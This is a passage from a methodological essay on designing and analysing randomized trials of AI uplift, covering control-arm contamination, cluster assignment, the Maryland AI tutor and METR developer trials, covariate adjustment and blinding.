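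When people in the control arm use AI, the measured effect shrinks and the trial needs more participants. Suppose 10% of people complete a task without AI and 30% complete it with AI, so the true effect is 20 percentage points. If a fifth of the control arm secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI arm does, the control arm's success rate rises to 14% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%). The measured effect is then 16 points, or 80% of the true one. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so the trial needs about 1.56 times as many people (1/0.8²), or 625 participants instead of 400.

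| Share of controls using AI | Measured effect, as a share of the true effect | Sample needed, relative to no contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1.11 times |
| 20% | 80% | 1.56 times |
| 40% | 60% | 2.78 times |
| 50% | 50% | 4 times |

A larger sample restores the chance of detecting an effect, but the estimate is still too small. In a trial of a new medicine, an underestimate works against the manufacturer, so statisticians often regard intention-to-treat analysis as cautious. In a trial of dangerous capabilities, however, contamination makes the system look safer than it is, so a careless trial can produce the result its sponsor would prefer.

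Contamination was rare in METR's 2025 trial. Becker and colleagues watched screen recordings of 54 tasks on which AI was forbidden and found that participants had used it on three, at least once apparently by accident. Recordings are better evidence than an exit survey like Active Site's, but they take time to review, and the team labelled 143 hours of video.

Supervision is the most reliable way to keep a control group from using AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay in proctored sessions, with or without AI. Access to AI raised scores on a knowledge test by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later. Because the sessions were proctored, the group assigned to work without AI actually did so. But nobody can proctor a whole semester, and many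 safety claims are about what people achieve over weeks.

For longer studies, researchers can use network and device filters like Active Site's, which require equipment and someone to update the list of blocked sites. Also blocking forums or ordinary search tools would weaken the control arm and make AI look more helpful than it is.

Paskov's interviewees also suggested an amnesty, a period after the study in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. This takes little effort and works best if participants are sure they will still be paid. The suggestion that researchers then exclude those who confess is less sound, because control participants who sought out a chatbot may have been the most ambitious or the most stuck, and researchers can't identify and exclude the people in the AI arm who would have done the same. It would be better to use the answers to estimate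 how much contamination occurred and correct for it, while still reporting the result for all participants.

### AI inside the search engine

A control participant who never opens a chatbot may still read AI summaries at the top of search results. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries. Becker and colleagues allowed search engines on tasks without AI and noted that search engines sometimes use AI in the background.

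Whether AI summaries count as contamination depends on the claim being tested. A study of what a new model adds for people who already have today's internet should let the control arm see the summaries, but a study of what AI adds altogether should remove them. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues made a similar point about coding assistants. Programmers had automatic completion long before GitHub Copilot, so Copilot's measured benefit depends on which older tools the control arm keeps.

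The choice matters more as AI spreads into ordinary software. Suppose three successive models each raise novices' success rate by 50% compared with the tools available just before. Each trial would report a ratio of 1.5, which might fall below any threshold for concern, but success would have risen by a factor of 3.4 overall. Another interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. A third arm with no AI would provide a fixed baseline but require 50% more participants.

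### Shared tips and assignment by group

AI can also reach the control arm through other people. A student with a chatbot might pass on a useful explanation to a classmate without one, or a colleague might describe a method the model suggested. Paskov and colleagues call this spillover, as opposed to contamination, and blocking websites does not prevent it.

It helps to keep the arms apart by putting them in different rooms, scheduling them at different times or recruiting people who are unlikely to meet. Separate rooms need more space and often more staff, and any other difference between the rooms becomes part of the comparison. Scheduling the arms at different times lets them share a room, but one arm may then work with a newer model or under a tighter deadline.

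The alternative is cluster assignment, in which chance assigns whole groups, such as classes or offices, so that people who talk to each other are in the same arm. It requires a larger sample. Students in one class share a teacher and a timetable, so their results tend to be alike, and 25 students from one class provide less information than 25 students from 25 classes. The intraclass correlation measures this likeness as the share of all variation in results that lies between groups. The required sample grows by a factor known as the design effect:

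design effect = 1 + (people per cluster − 1) × intraclass correlation

For clusters of 25 and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05, or 2.2, so a trial that would need 400 people under individual assignment needs 880, or about 36 classes. Researchers who analyse 400 people from such classes as if they were independent will get a confidence interval that is too narrow, and may mistake a difference between a few teachers for an effect of the treatment.

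Adding people to existing clusters adds less and less information. At a correlation of 0.05, a cluster never provides more information than 20 independent people, however large it is. With only one cluster in each arm, the calculation fails. UMass Amherst describes a study of two back-to-back sections (parallel classes) of an economics course, in which 29 students were encouraged to use AI and 28 were barred from it. The researchers found no measurable effect on exam scores. But if one class was livelier or better prepared, they could not have distinguished its advantage from an effect of AI, and that advantage could also have hidden a real effect.

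### The Maryland tutor trial

Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, used cluster assignment on a much larger scale. Their trial, at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses into blocks, then randomly chose which instructors' classes in each block would get an AI tutor. The tutor, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered questions on the course website and drew on materials the instructor had selected.

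Control classes carried on as usual, and nothing in the trial's design prevented their students from using ChatGPT. The trial therefore tests whether providing an official tutor helps students learn, which is a narrower question than whether AI does.

Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90. Across all the courses, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29. Its p-value was reported as below 0.10, so it presumably lies between 0.05 and 0.10, and the 95% interval would run from about −0.6 to just above zero.

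The same random assignment produces two estimates. One compares sections of the same course, which removes differences between academic subjects but leaves out some of the instructors. The other uses the full sample but has to compare courses that are only similar. Either choice is defensible, and both estimates have the same direction, but a reader who sees only the same-course estimate will think the evidence is stronger than it is. The abstract of the working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the same-course estimate for grades, while the conference version gives both.

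The trial is also less precise than its number of students suggests. There were about 79 students per instructor. If the intraclass correlation were 0.05, the design effect would be 4.9, and the 2,379 students would provide as much information as about 480 independent ones. A few strict markers assigned to the tutor arm by chance could shift its average.

Bartanen's main objection is that too few students used the tutor to plausibly explain the reported harm. Only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and roughly 40% of those had a single session. If the tutor harmed only the students who used it, and use was similar in the same-course sample, the harm per user would be 0.37 divided by 0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations. That would move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, which is too large a drop to believe from asking a chatbot a few questions.

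Low use alone does not make the comparison unfair, because instructors were still assigned the tutor at random. But such low use cannot explain most of the gap, much of which may be due to chance. Assignment may also have affected students who never opened the tutor. Instructors in the tutor arm received guidance, suggested talking points and weekly usage figures, and some may have taught differently as a result. Students may have taken the official tutor as permission to rely on other chatbots.

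Liu and colleagues offer survey evidence that people who used the tutor asked their instructors fewer questions than non-users in the same classes, but tutor use was not randomly assigned.

The trial also provides little evidence about AI that teaches step by step, because only two instructors ended the term with the tutor in the mode that guides students towards an answer instead of supplying it. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) contrasts the Maryland trial with a study with more hopeful results, which tested AI-supported mathematics practice for struggling middle-school pupils. The two studies tested different tools on different age groups, so both results could be right.

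### A treatment that changes during the trial

A chatbot can change overnight without a change of name. One of Paskov's interviewees, who was designing a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had started to refuse more requests. The earlier version was no longer available to the team.

An update leaves the comparison between arms fair if it reaches everyone in the AI arm at once and both arms work during the same weeks, as in the Active Site trial. The problem is more serious when only some participants in the AI arm get the update, because people in the same arm then receive different treatments. Researchers who don't know about the update cannot describe what they tested. An update is unlikely during a short laboratory study, but researchers should expect one in a study that lasts for months.

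*Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version for the length of the trial. This may not be enough, because the developer can also change the hidden instructions and safety filters around a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state both the exact version and the safety measures active during testing. The standard is meant for tests of models alone, but a trial with people needs the same details, because a model that refuses half of a participant's questions is a different treatment from one that answers them all.

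Researchers need the developer's cooperation to keep a model version fixed throughout a trial, and by the time a long trial is published, few people may still be using that version. A claim about one named model still requires a fixed version. If the claim is about what novices can do with whatever is on the market, updates during the trial are acceptable as long as researchers record when they happened.

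### Developers who would not work without AI

An early warning came after METR's 2025 trial, when one developer said they were unlikely to take part again because they did not want to give up AI on half of their work. In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with the same design, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the results did not reliably measure how much AI was helping.

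Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR believes the true benefit was probably larger, because the people and tasks AI would have helped most were missing.

More developers than before declined to join or stay, since taking part meant doing half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

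Random assignment cannot correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose developers have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four, so the average saving is 35%. If the developers withhold those four, the trial will find a saving of 5%, even with fair randomization and a flawless analysis. That result is correct for the six tasks in the trial but badly understates the saving across all of the developers' work.

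Some developers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This problem is different because it arises after assignment and makes the comparison itself unfair. If people abandon the hardest tasks only when they have to work without AI, the remaining tasks without AI are easier and quicker, and AI looks less useful than it is. In the first trial, such losses were small and nearly even. Developers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it, not counting 24 they deliberately dropped for reasons they said were unrelated to AI. Among developers who completed all their assigned tasks, the slowdown was still 21%.

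AI's effect was also harder to measure. Developers often did something else while they waited for an AI agent, so they struggled to say how long the first task had taken. Some used agents for kinds of work they would not have attempted otherwise, and some reported that quality differed between the two conditions. Time per task therefore doesn't capture everything AI changed.

METR listed six ways forward, and three of them keep random assignment:

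- **Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay.** More people should accept a few days without AI than several months, but each trial costs more per hour and covers a smaller range of work.
- **Tasks set by the researchers.** Developers can no longer hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. The trial loses the realism of the original design, in which people worked on their own projects.
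- **Assigning developers instead of tasks.** Each person either uses AI for everything or gives it up entirely. This reduces the selection of tasks, but it makes refusals more likely and has less power to detect an effect.

The other three are records of how developers use AI, better questionnaires, and tests of AI agents working alone. None of these requires anyone to give up AI, but they also lack a randomly assigned comparison group. Questionnaires have a poor record here, because the developers' own estimates in METR's first trial were very wrong.

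## What does adjusting for baseline differences gain, and why must it be fixed in advance?

In METR's 2025 trial, adjusting for the developers' own forecasts cut the estimated slowdown from 34% to 19%. A covariate is a fact about a participant or task that researchers record alongside the outcome, and a baseline covariate is one they record before assignment. Covariate adjustment corrects for chance imbalances between the arms. It also narrows the confidence interval, even when the arms are well matched.

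### The regression

Suppose participants take a pre-test, and chance then decides who attempts a harder task with AI and who attempts it without. The unadjusted estimate of AI's effect is the AI arm's average score on the task minus the control arm's. The adjusted estimate comes from a regression, which is a formula fitted to the data:

task score = a + b × AI + c × pre-test score + error

"AI" is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for people in the control arm. Software chooses a, b and c to minimize the sum of the squared errors. The number c is how many points on the task are associated with one extra point on the pre-test. The estimated effect of AI is b, the expected difference in task score between two people with the same pre-test score, one in each arm.

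If the AI arm beats the control arm by 10 points on the task but was already 4 points ahead on the pre-test, and c is 0.5, then the pre-test difference accounts for 2 of the 10 points (0.5 × 4) and b is 8. If the arms had tied on the pre-test, b would be 10, the same as the unadjusted estimate but with a narrower interval.

Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, explains the gain in precision with an old problem from botany. A researcher wanted to know the average area of the leaves on a plant. Weighing a leaf is quicker than measuring its area, so the researcher weighed every leaf and measured the area of only a few. If the measured leaves were lighter than average, their average area was probably too small, and the researcher could correct it upwards. Similarly, researchers running a trial see how people perform with AI only in the AI arm, but they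 have pre-test scores for everyone.

### How much precision it buys

The gain depends on the correlation between the covariate and the outcome, written r, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line. It is 0 if they have no linear relationship and 1 if they rise together perfectly. Adjustment in effect replaces each task score Y with Y − cX, the part of the score that the pre-test X does not predict. If σ stands for a standard deviation, the variance (the standard deviation squared) of that remainder is:

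variance of (Y − cX) = σ<sub>Y</sub>² − 2c × r × σ<sub>X</sub> × σ<sub>Y</sub> + c² × σ<sub>X</sub>²

This variance is smallest when c = r × σ<sub>Y</sub>/σ<sub>X</sub>, where it equals σ<sub>Y</sub>² × (1 − r²). The variance of the estimated effect is proportional to the variance of individual scores, so adjustment also multiplies the effect's variance by about 1 − r². With r = 0.6 the factor is 0.64, so 150 participants with adjustment give about the same precision as 150/0.64, or about 234, without it.

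| Correlation with the outcome (r) | Variance left (1 − r²) | Unadjusted sample that 150 people match | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 156 | 98% |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 179 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 234 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 417 | 60% |

The rule is an approximation for reasonably large trials, because researchers have to estimate c from the same data. Under the rule, halving the correlation cuts the gain to a quarter, so weak covariates add very little.

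A correlation of 0.6 is optimistic for many studies. Lin reanalysed an experiment on 157 male students at a Canadian university, which tested whether cash awards improved first-year grades. Adjusting for high-school grades reduced the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, from 0.158 to 0.146 grade points. This cut the variance by 15%, which is equivalent to adding about 27 students. Lin also cites a review of eight social experiments. In that review, covariates explained more than 30% of the variance (r above about 0.55) only for standardized test scores and medical costs, and only when they included an earlier measurement of the outcome.

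Trials of dangerous capabilities can rarely use an earlier measurement of that kind. If novices have never cloned DNA, nearly all of them will fail a cloning pre-test, so it will predict almost nothing about their later results. Adjustment also helps less when success is rare. In the Active Site trial, only nine of the 153 people completed all three core tasks. Even if a skill test had produced bell-shaped scores and the top 6% of scorers had been exactly the people who succeeded, the scores would have had a correlation of only about 0.5 with success, because they would also have varied among the many people who failed. The regression above would then have cut the variance by a quarter at best, and with a realistic test it would have cut it by much less.

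### What researchers may adjust for

Prior skill, a pre-test score and earlier experience with AI count as baseline variables if researchers record them before assignment. Baseline variables exclude anything the treatment can change, such as hours of AI use, the number of messages sent, and confidence halfway through the study.

Adjusting for something that AI itself changes can make AI look harmful when it helps. Suppose, as an invented example, that each arm has 100 people, half of them able and half less able. Without AI, only the able people come up with a workable plan, and with AI everyone does. Of those with a workable plan, 60% of the able and 20% of the less able succeed. Nobody succeeds without one. AI therefore raises the success rate from 30% to 40%. Now suppose a researcher "controls for planning" by comparing only the people who had a workable plan. In the control arm these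 are the 50 able people, 60% of whom succeed. In the AI arm they are all 100 people, 40% of whom succeed. AI now appears to do harm because the control group contains only able people, while the AI group also contains the less able.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on adjustment for baseline covariates in clinical trials* (2015) excludes such variables from the main analysis because adjusting for them may hide or exaggerate the effect. Its examples are treatment length, patient compliance and use of rescue medication.

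A measure can be unsuitable for adjustment solely because of when it was taken. Hong and colleagues, for example, surveyed opinions about language models at the fifth session, which was too late to adjust for them safely.

### Freedman's criticism and Lin's reply

The regression assumes that AI adds the same b points to everyone's score, and that a point on the pre-test is worth the same c points in both arms. But a chatbot might help weak participants a lot and strong ones hardly at all. Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, objected that random assignment does not justify these assumptions, because it guarantees only that chance decided who went into which arm. Freedman proved that without the assumptions, adjustment can make an estimate less precise, even in very large trials. The usual formulas can also give the wrong standard error, and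 the adjusted estimate is biased, though the bias shrinks as the trial grows.

Lin accepted the mathematics but showed that in large enough trials these problems are either minor or easy to fix. The main repair is to let the value of a pre-test point differ between the arms:

task score = a + b × AI + c × (pre-test − average) + d × AI × (pre-test − average) + error

The last term before the error is an interaction. Subtracting the average pre-test score of all participants keeps b as the average effect of AI. In large samples, this version is never less precise than the unadjusted comparison, even if the true relationship is not a straight line. Lin recommends calculating the standard errors with a "sandwich" formula that does not rely on the regression being correct. The adjusted estimate's bias shrinks in proportion to the sample size, while its standard error shrinks only in proportion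 to the square root of the sample size, so in a large trial the bias is too small to matter.

Lin tested this on 1,000 simulated people under conditions chosen to make adjustment perform badly. When three-quarters of them were in one arm, the estimate's standard deviation over repeated trials was 0.093 without adjustment, 0.171 with the ordinary regression and 0.081 with the interaction added. When the arms were equal, it was 0.053 without adjustment and 0.047 with either kind.

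When the arms are equal in size, the ordinary regression makes the right correction because its errors cancel out. Suppose each extra pre-test point predicts 10 more task points with AI and 2 more without, and the AI arm's pre-test average is one point below the overall average. With equal arms, the control arm's average is one point above it. The right correction adds 10 to the AI arm's result and subtracts 2 from the control arm's, which raises the estimated effect by 12. The ordinary regression uses a compromise value of about 6 for both arms, so it adds 6 and subtracts 6, which also raises the effect by 12. If the AI arm is instead nine times the size of the control arm, the control arm's average is nine points above the overall average and the right correction is 28. The compromise value is then about 9.2, so the ordinary regression makes a correction of about 92.

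Most two-arm AI trials with equal groups can therefore use regression with or without interactions. A trial that adds a third arm without AI should include the interactions, because Freedman showed that with three arms, regression without them can lose precision even when the arms are the same size.

*A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) presents Lin's version as resolving Freedman's critique. Freedman wanted researchers to report the simple averages and success rates before any regression, and Lin agreed. Lin thinks the best remaining arguments for the unadjusted estimate are that it is transparent and that researchers can't have produced it by trying many models and keeping the one they liked best.

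### Yes-or-no outcomes

Many safety studies record only whether a person succeeded. Researchers usually analyse such outcomes with logistic regression. The adjusted odds ratio from this method estimates a different quantity from the unadjusted one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) illustrates this with an imaginary drug in *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023). Half the patients carry a biological marker.

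| Group | Success with the drug | Success with placebo | Odds ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the marker | 80.0% | 33.3% | 8.0 | 46.7 |
| Without the marker | 25.0% | 4.0% | 8.0 | 21.0 |
| Everyone | 52.5% | 18.7% | 4.8 | 33.8 |

The odds ratio is 8.0 in both groups but 4.8 for everyone together, because odds do not average the way percentages do. The random assignment worked properly, and a larger trial would show the same gap. The overall difference in percentage points is 33.8, which is close to midway between the two groups' differences of 46.7 and 21.0, as one would expect.

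Adjusting for the marker gives an odds ratio of 8.0, which measures how much the drug changes the odds of success for a patient whose marker status is known. The unadjusted odds ratio of 4.8 measures how much the odds would change across the whole population if everyone took the drug. Two AI trials with identical effects could therefore have very different published odds ratios if researchers adjusted for skill in only one. A safety claim about how many more novices would succeed is about the whole population. The FDA asks researchers to state in advance which of the two effects they will estimate.

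Researchers can adjust and still estimate the population effect. In one method the FDA describes, they fit the logistic regression and use it to predict every participant's chance of success with the treatment, whichever arm the person was in. They average those predictions, do the same for the control condition, and compare the two averages. The result can be a difference in percentage points, a ratio of percentages or an odds ratio. Freedman warned that the usual adjusted odds ratio may be severely biased, but pointed out that averaging predicted probabilities avoids the problem.

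### What the regulators ask for

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and the agency still accepts an unadjusted main analysis. The agency recommends choosing the covariates most likely to predict the outcome, based on published research or earlier trials, and keeping their number small relative to the sample. Researchers who stratified the assignment by some trait should generally adjust for that trait too. On the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*, the agency's statistician Dan Rubin called adjustment "low hanging fruit" because it uses information that a trial collects anyway. Pirondini et al. (2022) conclude that too many recent cardiovascular trials leave adjustment out of their main analysis.

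The FDA is stricter about timing. It says researchers should specify the detailed procedure for adjustment before anyone sees results by arm, and its reviewers give more weight to that analysis than to any devised later. The European Medicines Agency explains that if the plan is ambiguous, several analyses may be equally valid, and a company will struggle to show that it did not choose among them based on the data.

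The European agency also rejects adjusting for whatever turns out to be unbalanced, because deciding afterwards which chance imbalances matter is another way to choose a result. In the Active Site trial, for example, an analyst might want to correct for the uneven split of bachelor's degrees between the arms. The agency would have the analyst report that adjustment as a check on the planned analysis. The agency also rejects testing whether baseline differences are statistically significant. If the assignment was truly random, chance caused every difference, so there is nothing to test.

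The FDA allows interactions between treatment and baseline variables in the main regression, provided the result is still an average effect, while the European agency wants them left out. In a trial with two arms of equal size, including them makes little difference to precision.

For a plan to be usable, researchers must specify which covariates to include, whether to enter experience as a number of years or as a category, and how to handle people who skipped the question about experience. Dropping those people would break the intention-to-treat principle.

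### Eight models from three covariates

Suppose a team records prior skill, AI experience and pre-test score but does not commit to using any of them. It can adjust for any combination of the three, including none, which gives eight possible statistical models. If each covariate can also enter as either a number or a category, there are 27. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that AI trials add further hidden choices, including how researchers prepare the data and specify the model.

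If AI had no effect and the eight tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 0.05 level 34% of the time. The real rate is lower because the tests all use the same outcomes, which makes them far from independent. Researchers have estimated this rate for similar cases by simulating many experiments in which the treatment has no effect.

*Using independent covariates in experimental designs* (Wang, Sparks and colleagues, 2017) found that one optional covariate raised the false-positive rate from 5% to less than 8%. With five optional covariates tried one at a time, the rate was 10% in one scenario and 16% when all five strongly predicted the outcome. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated a researcher who could adjust for gender or look for an effect that differed by gender, and counted any significant result as a success. The false-positive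 rate was 11.7%.

Simmons and colleagues also showed that such freedom can produce a false result with data from real people. They had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that the students who heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, according to their dates of birth (p = 0.040). A song cannot change a listener's age. The team got this result by making several flexible choices and at first reporting only the ones that worked. Their remedy includes requiring anyone who reports an adjusted result to report the unadjusted one too.

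Wang and colleagues are more lenient than the regulators about unplanned covariates. In one of their typical scenarios, with 160 participants, adjusting for a single unplanned covariate raised the chance of detecting a real effect by about 10 percentage points, as much as adding 44 participants would have. They think this gain justifies a slightly higher false-positive rate when data are hard to collect, provided the researcher labels the analysis exploratory and repeats the study. But they call it ideal to choose the covariate in advance, because that gives the extra precision without raising the false-positive rate.

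These simulations assume that the researcher wants to find an effect. A developer testing its own AI model for dangerous capabilities may hope to find no effect, and could pick whichever of the eight statistical models gives the smallest or least certain estimate of uplift. The false-positive rate would then fall, but real dangers would be easier to miss. Fixing the analysis plan in advance prevents both kinds of selection.

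### Why AI experience is hard to measure

AI experience seems an obvious covariate, since people who prompt well and can spot a bad answer should get more from a chatbot. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. The interviewees suggested measuring this skill when recruiting, training everyone beforehand, or controlling for skill in the analysis. Controlling for skill is sound only if researchers measured it before assignment and named it in their plan.

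The easiest way to measure skill with AI is a questionnaire about how often people use it, but frequent users are not necessarily skilled. Asking people to rate their own skill may be no better, since the developers in METR's first trial misjudged even whether AI had sped them up. Adjusting for a noisy measure does not bias a randomized comparison, but it loses most of the precision that adjusting for true skill would gain. If true skill has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, and a questionnaire has a correlation of 0.5 with true skill, the questionnaire will have a correlation of about 0.3 with the outcome. Adjusting for the questionnaire then reduces the variance by 9%, while adjusting for true skill would reduce it by 36%.

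Adjusting for even a perfect measure of skill with chatbots may help less than expected, because that skill should matter mainly in the arm with access to a chatbot. When the arms are the same size and scores vary about as much in each, the gain depends on the average of the measure's correlations with scores in the two arms. If the correlation is 0.4 in the AI arm and zero in the control arm, the average is 0.2, so adjustment removes 4% of the variance instead of the 16% it would remove with a correlation of 0.4 in both arms.

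Experience with AI may be more useful for showing whom the AI helps. An average over casual users could understate what a practised attacker would gain. If researchers expect the effect to differ between groups, the European Medicines Agency advises designing the trial to estimate it in each group separately, because a test for interaction often misses real differences.

A practical test before assignment, in which people use a chatbot on a problem unrelated to the study, would measure skill more directly. But it takes time, and it gives people in the control arm practice with a tool they won't be allowed to use in the study. Its results would also go out of date quickly. The FDA suggests using earlier trials to find good covariates, which works when the link between a covariate and the outcome, such as a patient's age and an illness, stays much the same for years. But a prompting technique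 that separated good users from poor ones in 2025 may make no difference with a newer model.

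## Who can be blinded when participants can see the AI?

Covariate adjustment deals with differences that exist before assignment, but it can't correct for how people react once they learn which arm they are in. They may work harder, lose heart or rate themselves differently. *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, an overview of medical practice, warns that no statistical technique reliably removes this kind of bias once it has entered a trial. Blinding is meant to prevent it. Participants in an AI trial can usually see whether they have a chatbot, but researchers can still blind many of the other people involved.

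### Participants, staff, assessors and analysts

The phrase "double blind" does not specify who was unaware of the assignments. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore asks researchers to report blinding separately for each role.

| Role | Bias that blinding removes | Feasibility in an AI trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Changes in effort, dropping out, slanted self-reports | Rare when the comparison is AI against no AI |
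| Staff | Uneven help or encouragement | Possible for staff who never see participants' screens |
| Outcome assessors | Generous or harsh marking of one arm | Usually possible, unless the work shows traces of AI |
| Analysts | Choosing exclusions or tests that favour a result | Nearly always possible |

*Blinding in Clinical Trials* summarizes research showing that participants who know they are in the control arm tend to drop out more often than those getting the treatment. If this happens in a trial that counts dropouts as failures, as Active Site's did, AI will look more helpful than it is. *Principles and Guidelines* adds that access to AI may itself raise motivation, and suggests logging active time and revisions to detect differences in effort.

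Surgeons face a similar problem, since they normally know which operation they are performing. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* describes trials of a palate implant in which the manufacturer supplied identical delivery devices, some of them empty, so that even the surgeon did not know who received an implant. Software can similarly blind much of the staff of an AI trial. The study platform switches the chatbot on or off, and staff who answer questions about pay or scheduling see only a participant number. Active Site used coded samples to blind its assessors.

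Analysts can work from a file that labels the arms A and B until they have written their code and settled every exclusion. Someone else has to prepare the file and remove any column that would reveal the arms, such as a count of messages to the chatbot.

Psychotherapy is perhaps the closest medical parallel, because patients know whether they are getting therapy. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* examined 52 such trials, and 44 reported blinded assessors. But half of the 52 relied on questionnaires that patients filled in about themselves, so the assessors were in effect patients who knew which treatment they were getting. Trials of whether chatbots cause loneliness or dependence have the same weakness when they rely on participants' own reports.

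### How much blinding matters in medicine

The most direct evidence comes from trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, the team divided the odds ratio from the unblinded assessors by the odds ratio from the blinded ones. The odds were of failure, so a result below 1 meant that the unblinded assessors were more optimistic about the treatment. The average was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96).

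For example, suppose half the control patients fail and blinded assessors find an odds ratio of 0.8. The failure rate with treatment is then 44%, a benefit of 6 percentage points. Multiplying the odds ratio by 0.64 gives 0.51, which corresponds to a failure rate of 34% and an apparent benefit of 16 points.

Reclassifying a median of 3% of the patients in each trial would have removed this bias. Unblinded assessors were lenient in both arms, but more so in the treatment arm, where they recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors, compared with 18% fewer in the control arm.

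*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013) examined ratings from 16 trials with 2,854 patients. Unblinded assessors inflated the treatment effect by 0.23 standard deviations, or 68% (interval 14% to 230%), compared with blinded assessors.

A larger study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), compared whole trials instead of assessors and found no such pattern. It covered 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of several trials on one question), each of which included both blinded and unblinded trials. The average ratio, where 1 means no difference, was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18) for assessors of subjective outcomes and 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) for patients reporting their own outcomes.

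Moustgaard and colleagues found the result surprising and offer three explanations. Blinding may matter less on average than researchers believe, comparisons between trials may be unreliable, or the estimates may be too imprecise. They still recommend blinding wherever feasible.

Imprecision could easily explain the result for patients, since the interval allows for an exaggeration of 39%. It is a weaker explanation for assessors, because their interval overlaps with the one from 2012 only between 0.86 and 0.96. If both studies measured the same thing, the average exaggeration would be between 4% and 14%. More likely, they measured different things, because trials without blinding also differ from blinded trials in other ways. They may recruit more varied patients and supervise treatment less closely, which would shrink the measured benefit and hide the effect of unblinded assessment. Comparing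 a blinded and an unblinded assessor of the same patient avoids this problem, but few trials use both, and those that do may be the ones where researchers already suspected bias.

Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) reviewed 41 studies of this kind in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*. They concluded with high certainty that unblinded assessors exaggerate effects on subjective outcomes (ratio 0.69), and with moderate certainty that unblinded patients exaggerate effects when reporting on themselves (ratio 0.36). They were uncertain about the effect of blinding analysts or care providers. The review probably includes Hróbjartsson's studies, so it does not independently confirm them.

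Bias can also make a treatment look safer. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found that odds ratios for harm were about a third lower in trials with unblinded participants than in blinded ones (ratio 0.68, interval 0.53 to 0.88). This comparison is also between trials, so it has the same risk of confounding. If the finding applies to AI, people who are pleased to have a chatbot may under-report its harms.

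For an AI trial, this evidence makes blinding most valuable when a grader has to judge an essay or an attack plan.

### Sham AI and the placebo effect

Researchers have tested how belief in AI affects people by telling them they have AI help when they don't. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two such experiments, with 369 and 100 participants. Participants solved word puzzles either with no support or with what they believed was an AI that adapted to them. Neither condition used AI, and the puzzles were equally hard. People who believed they had AI support expected to perform better, and after finishing the puzzles they still thought they had done better.

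Participants with higher expectations also solved more puzzles. But this does not prove that the false description improved anyone's performance, because people who are good at word puzzles have reason to expect to do well.

People's beliefs about an AI can also affect their experience. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Denisova and Cairns in which players enjoyed a game more when they expected it to contain an adaptive AI, even though the game did not adapt.

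*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports a later experiment in which people did a standard pointing task with a computer mouse. Telling them that the mouse had AI support raised their expectations, but they did not perform measurably better or rate their performance higher afterwards. This may be because people are familiar with mice and can quickly tell whether a pointer is moving faster. A novice doing unfamiliar laboratory work gets less immediate feedback, so a false belief could last longer and have more influence on whether the person persists.

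In these experiments, calling something AI reliably changed what people expected but only sometimes changed what they did. An expectancy effect is therefore more likely to distort a trial that asks people how much AI helped them than one that counts finished tasks.

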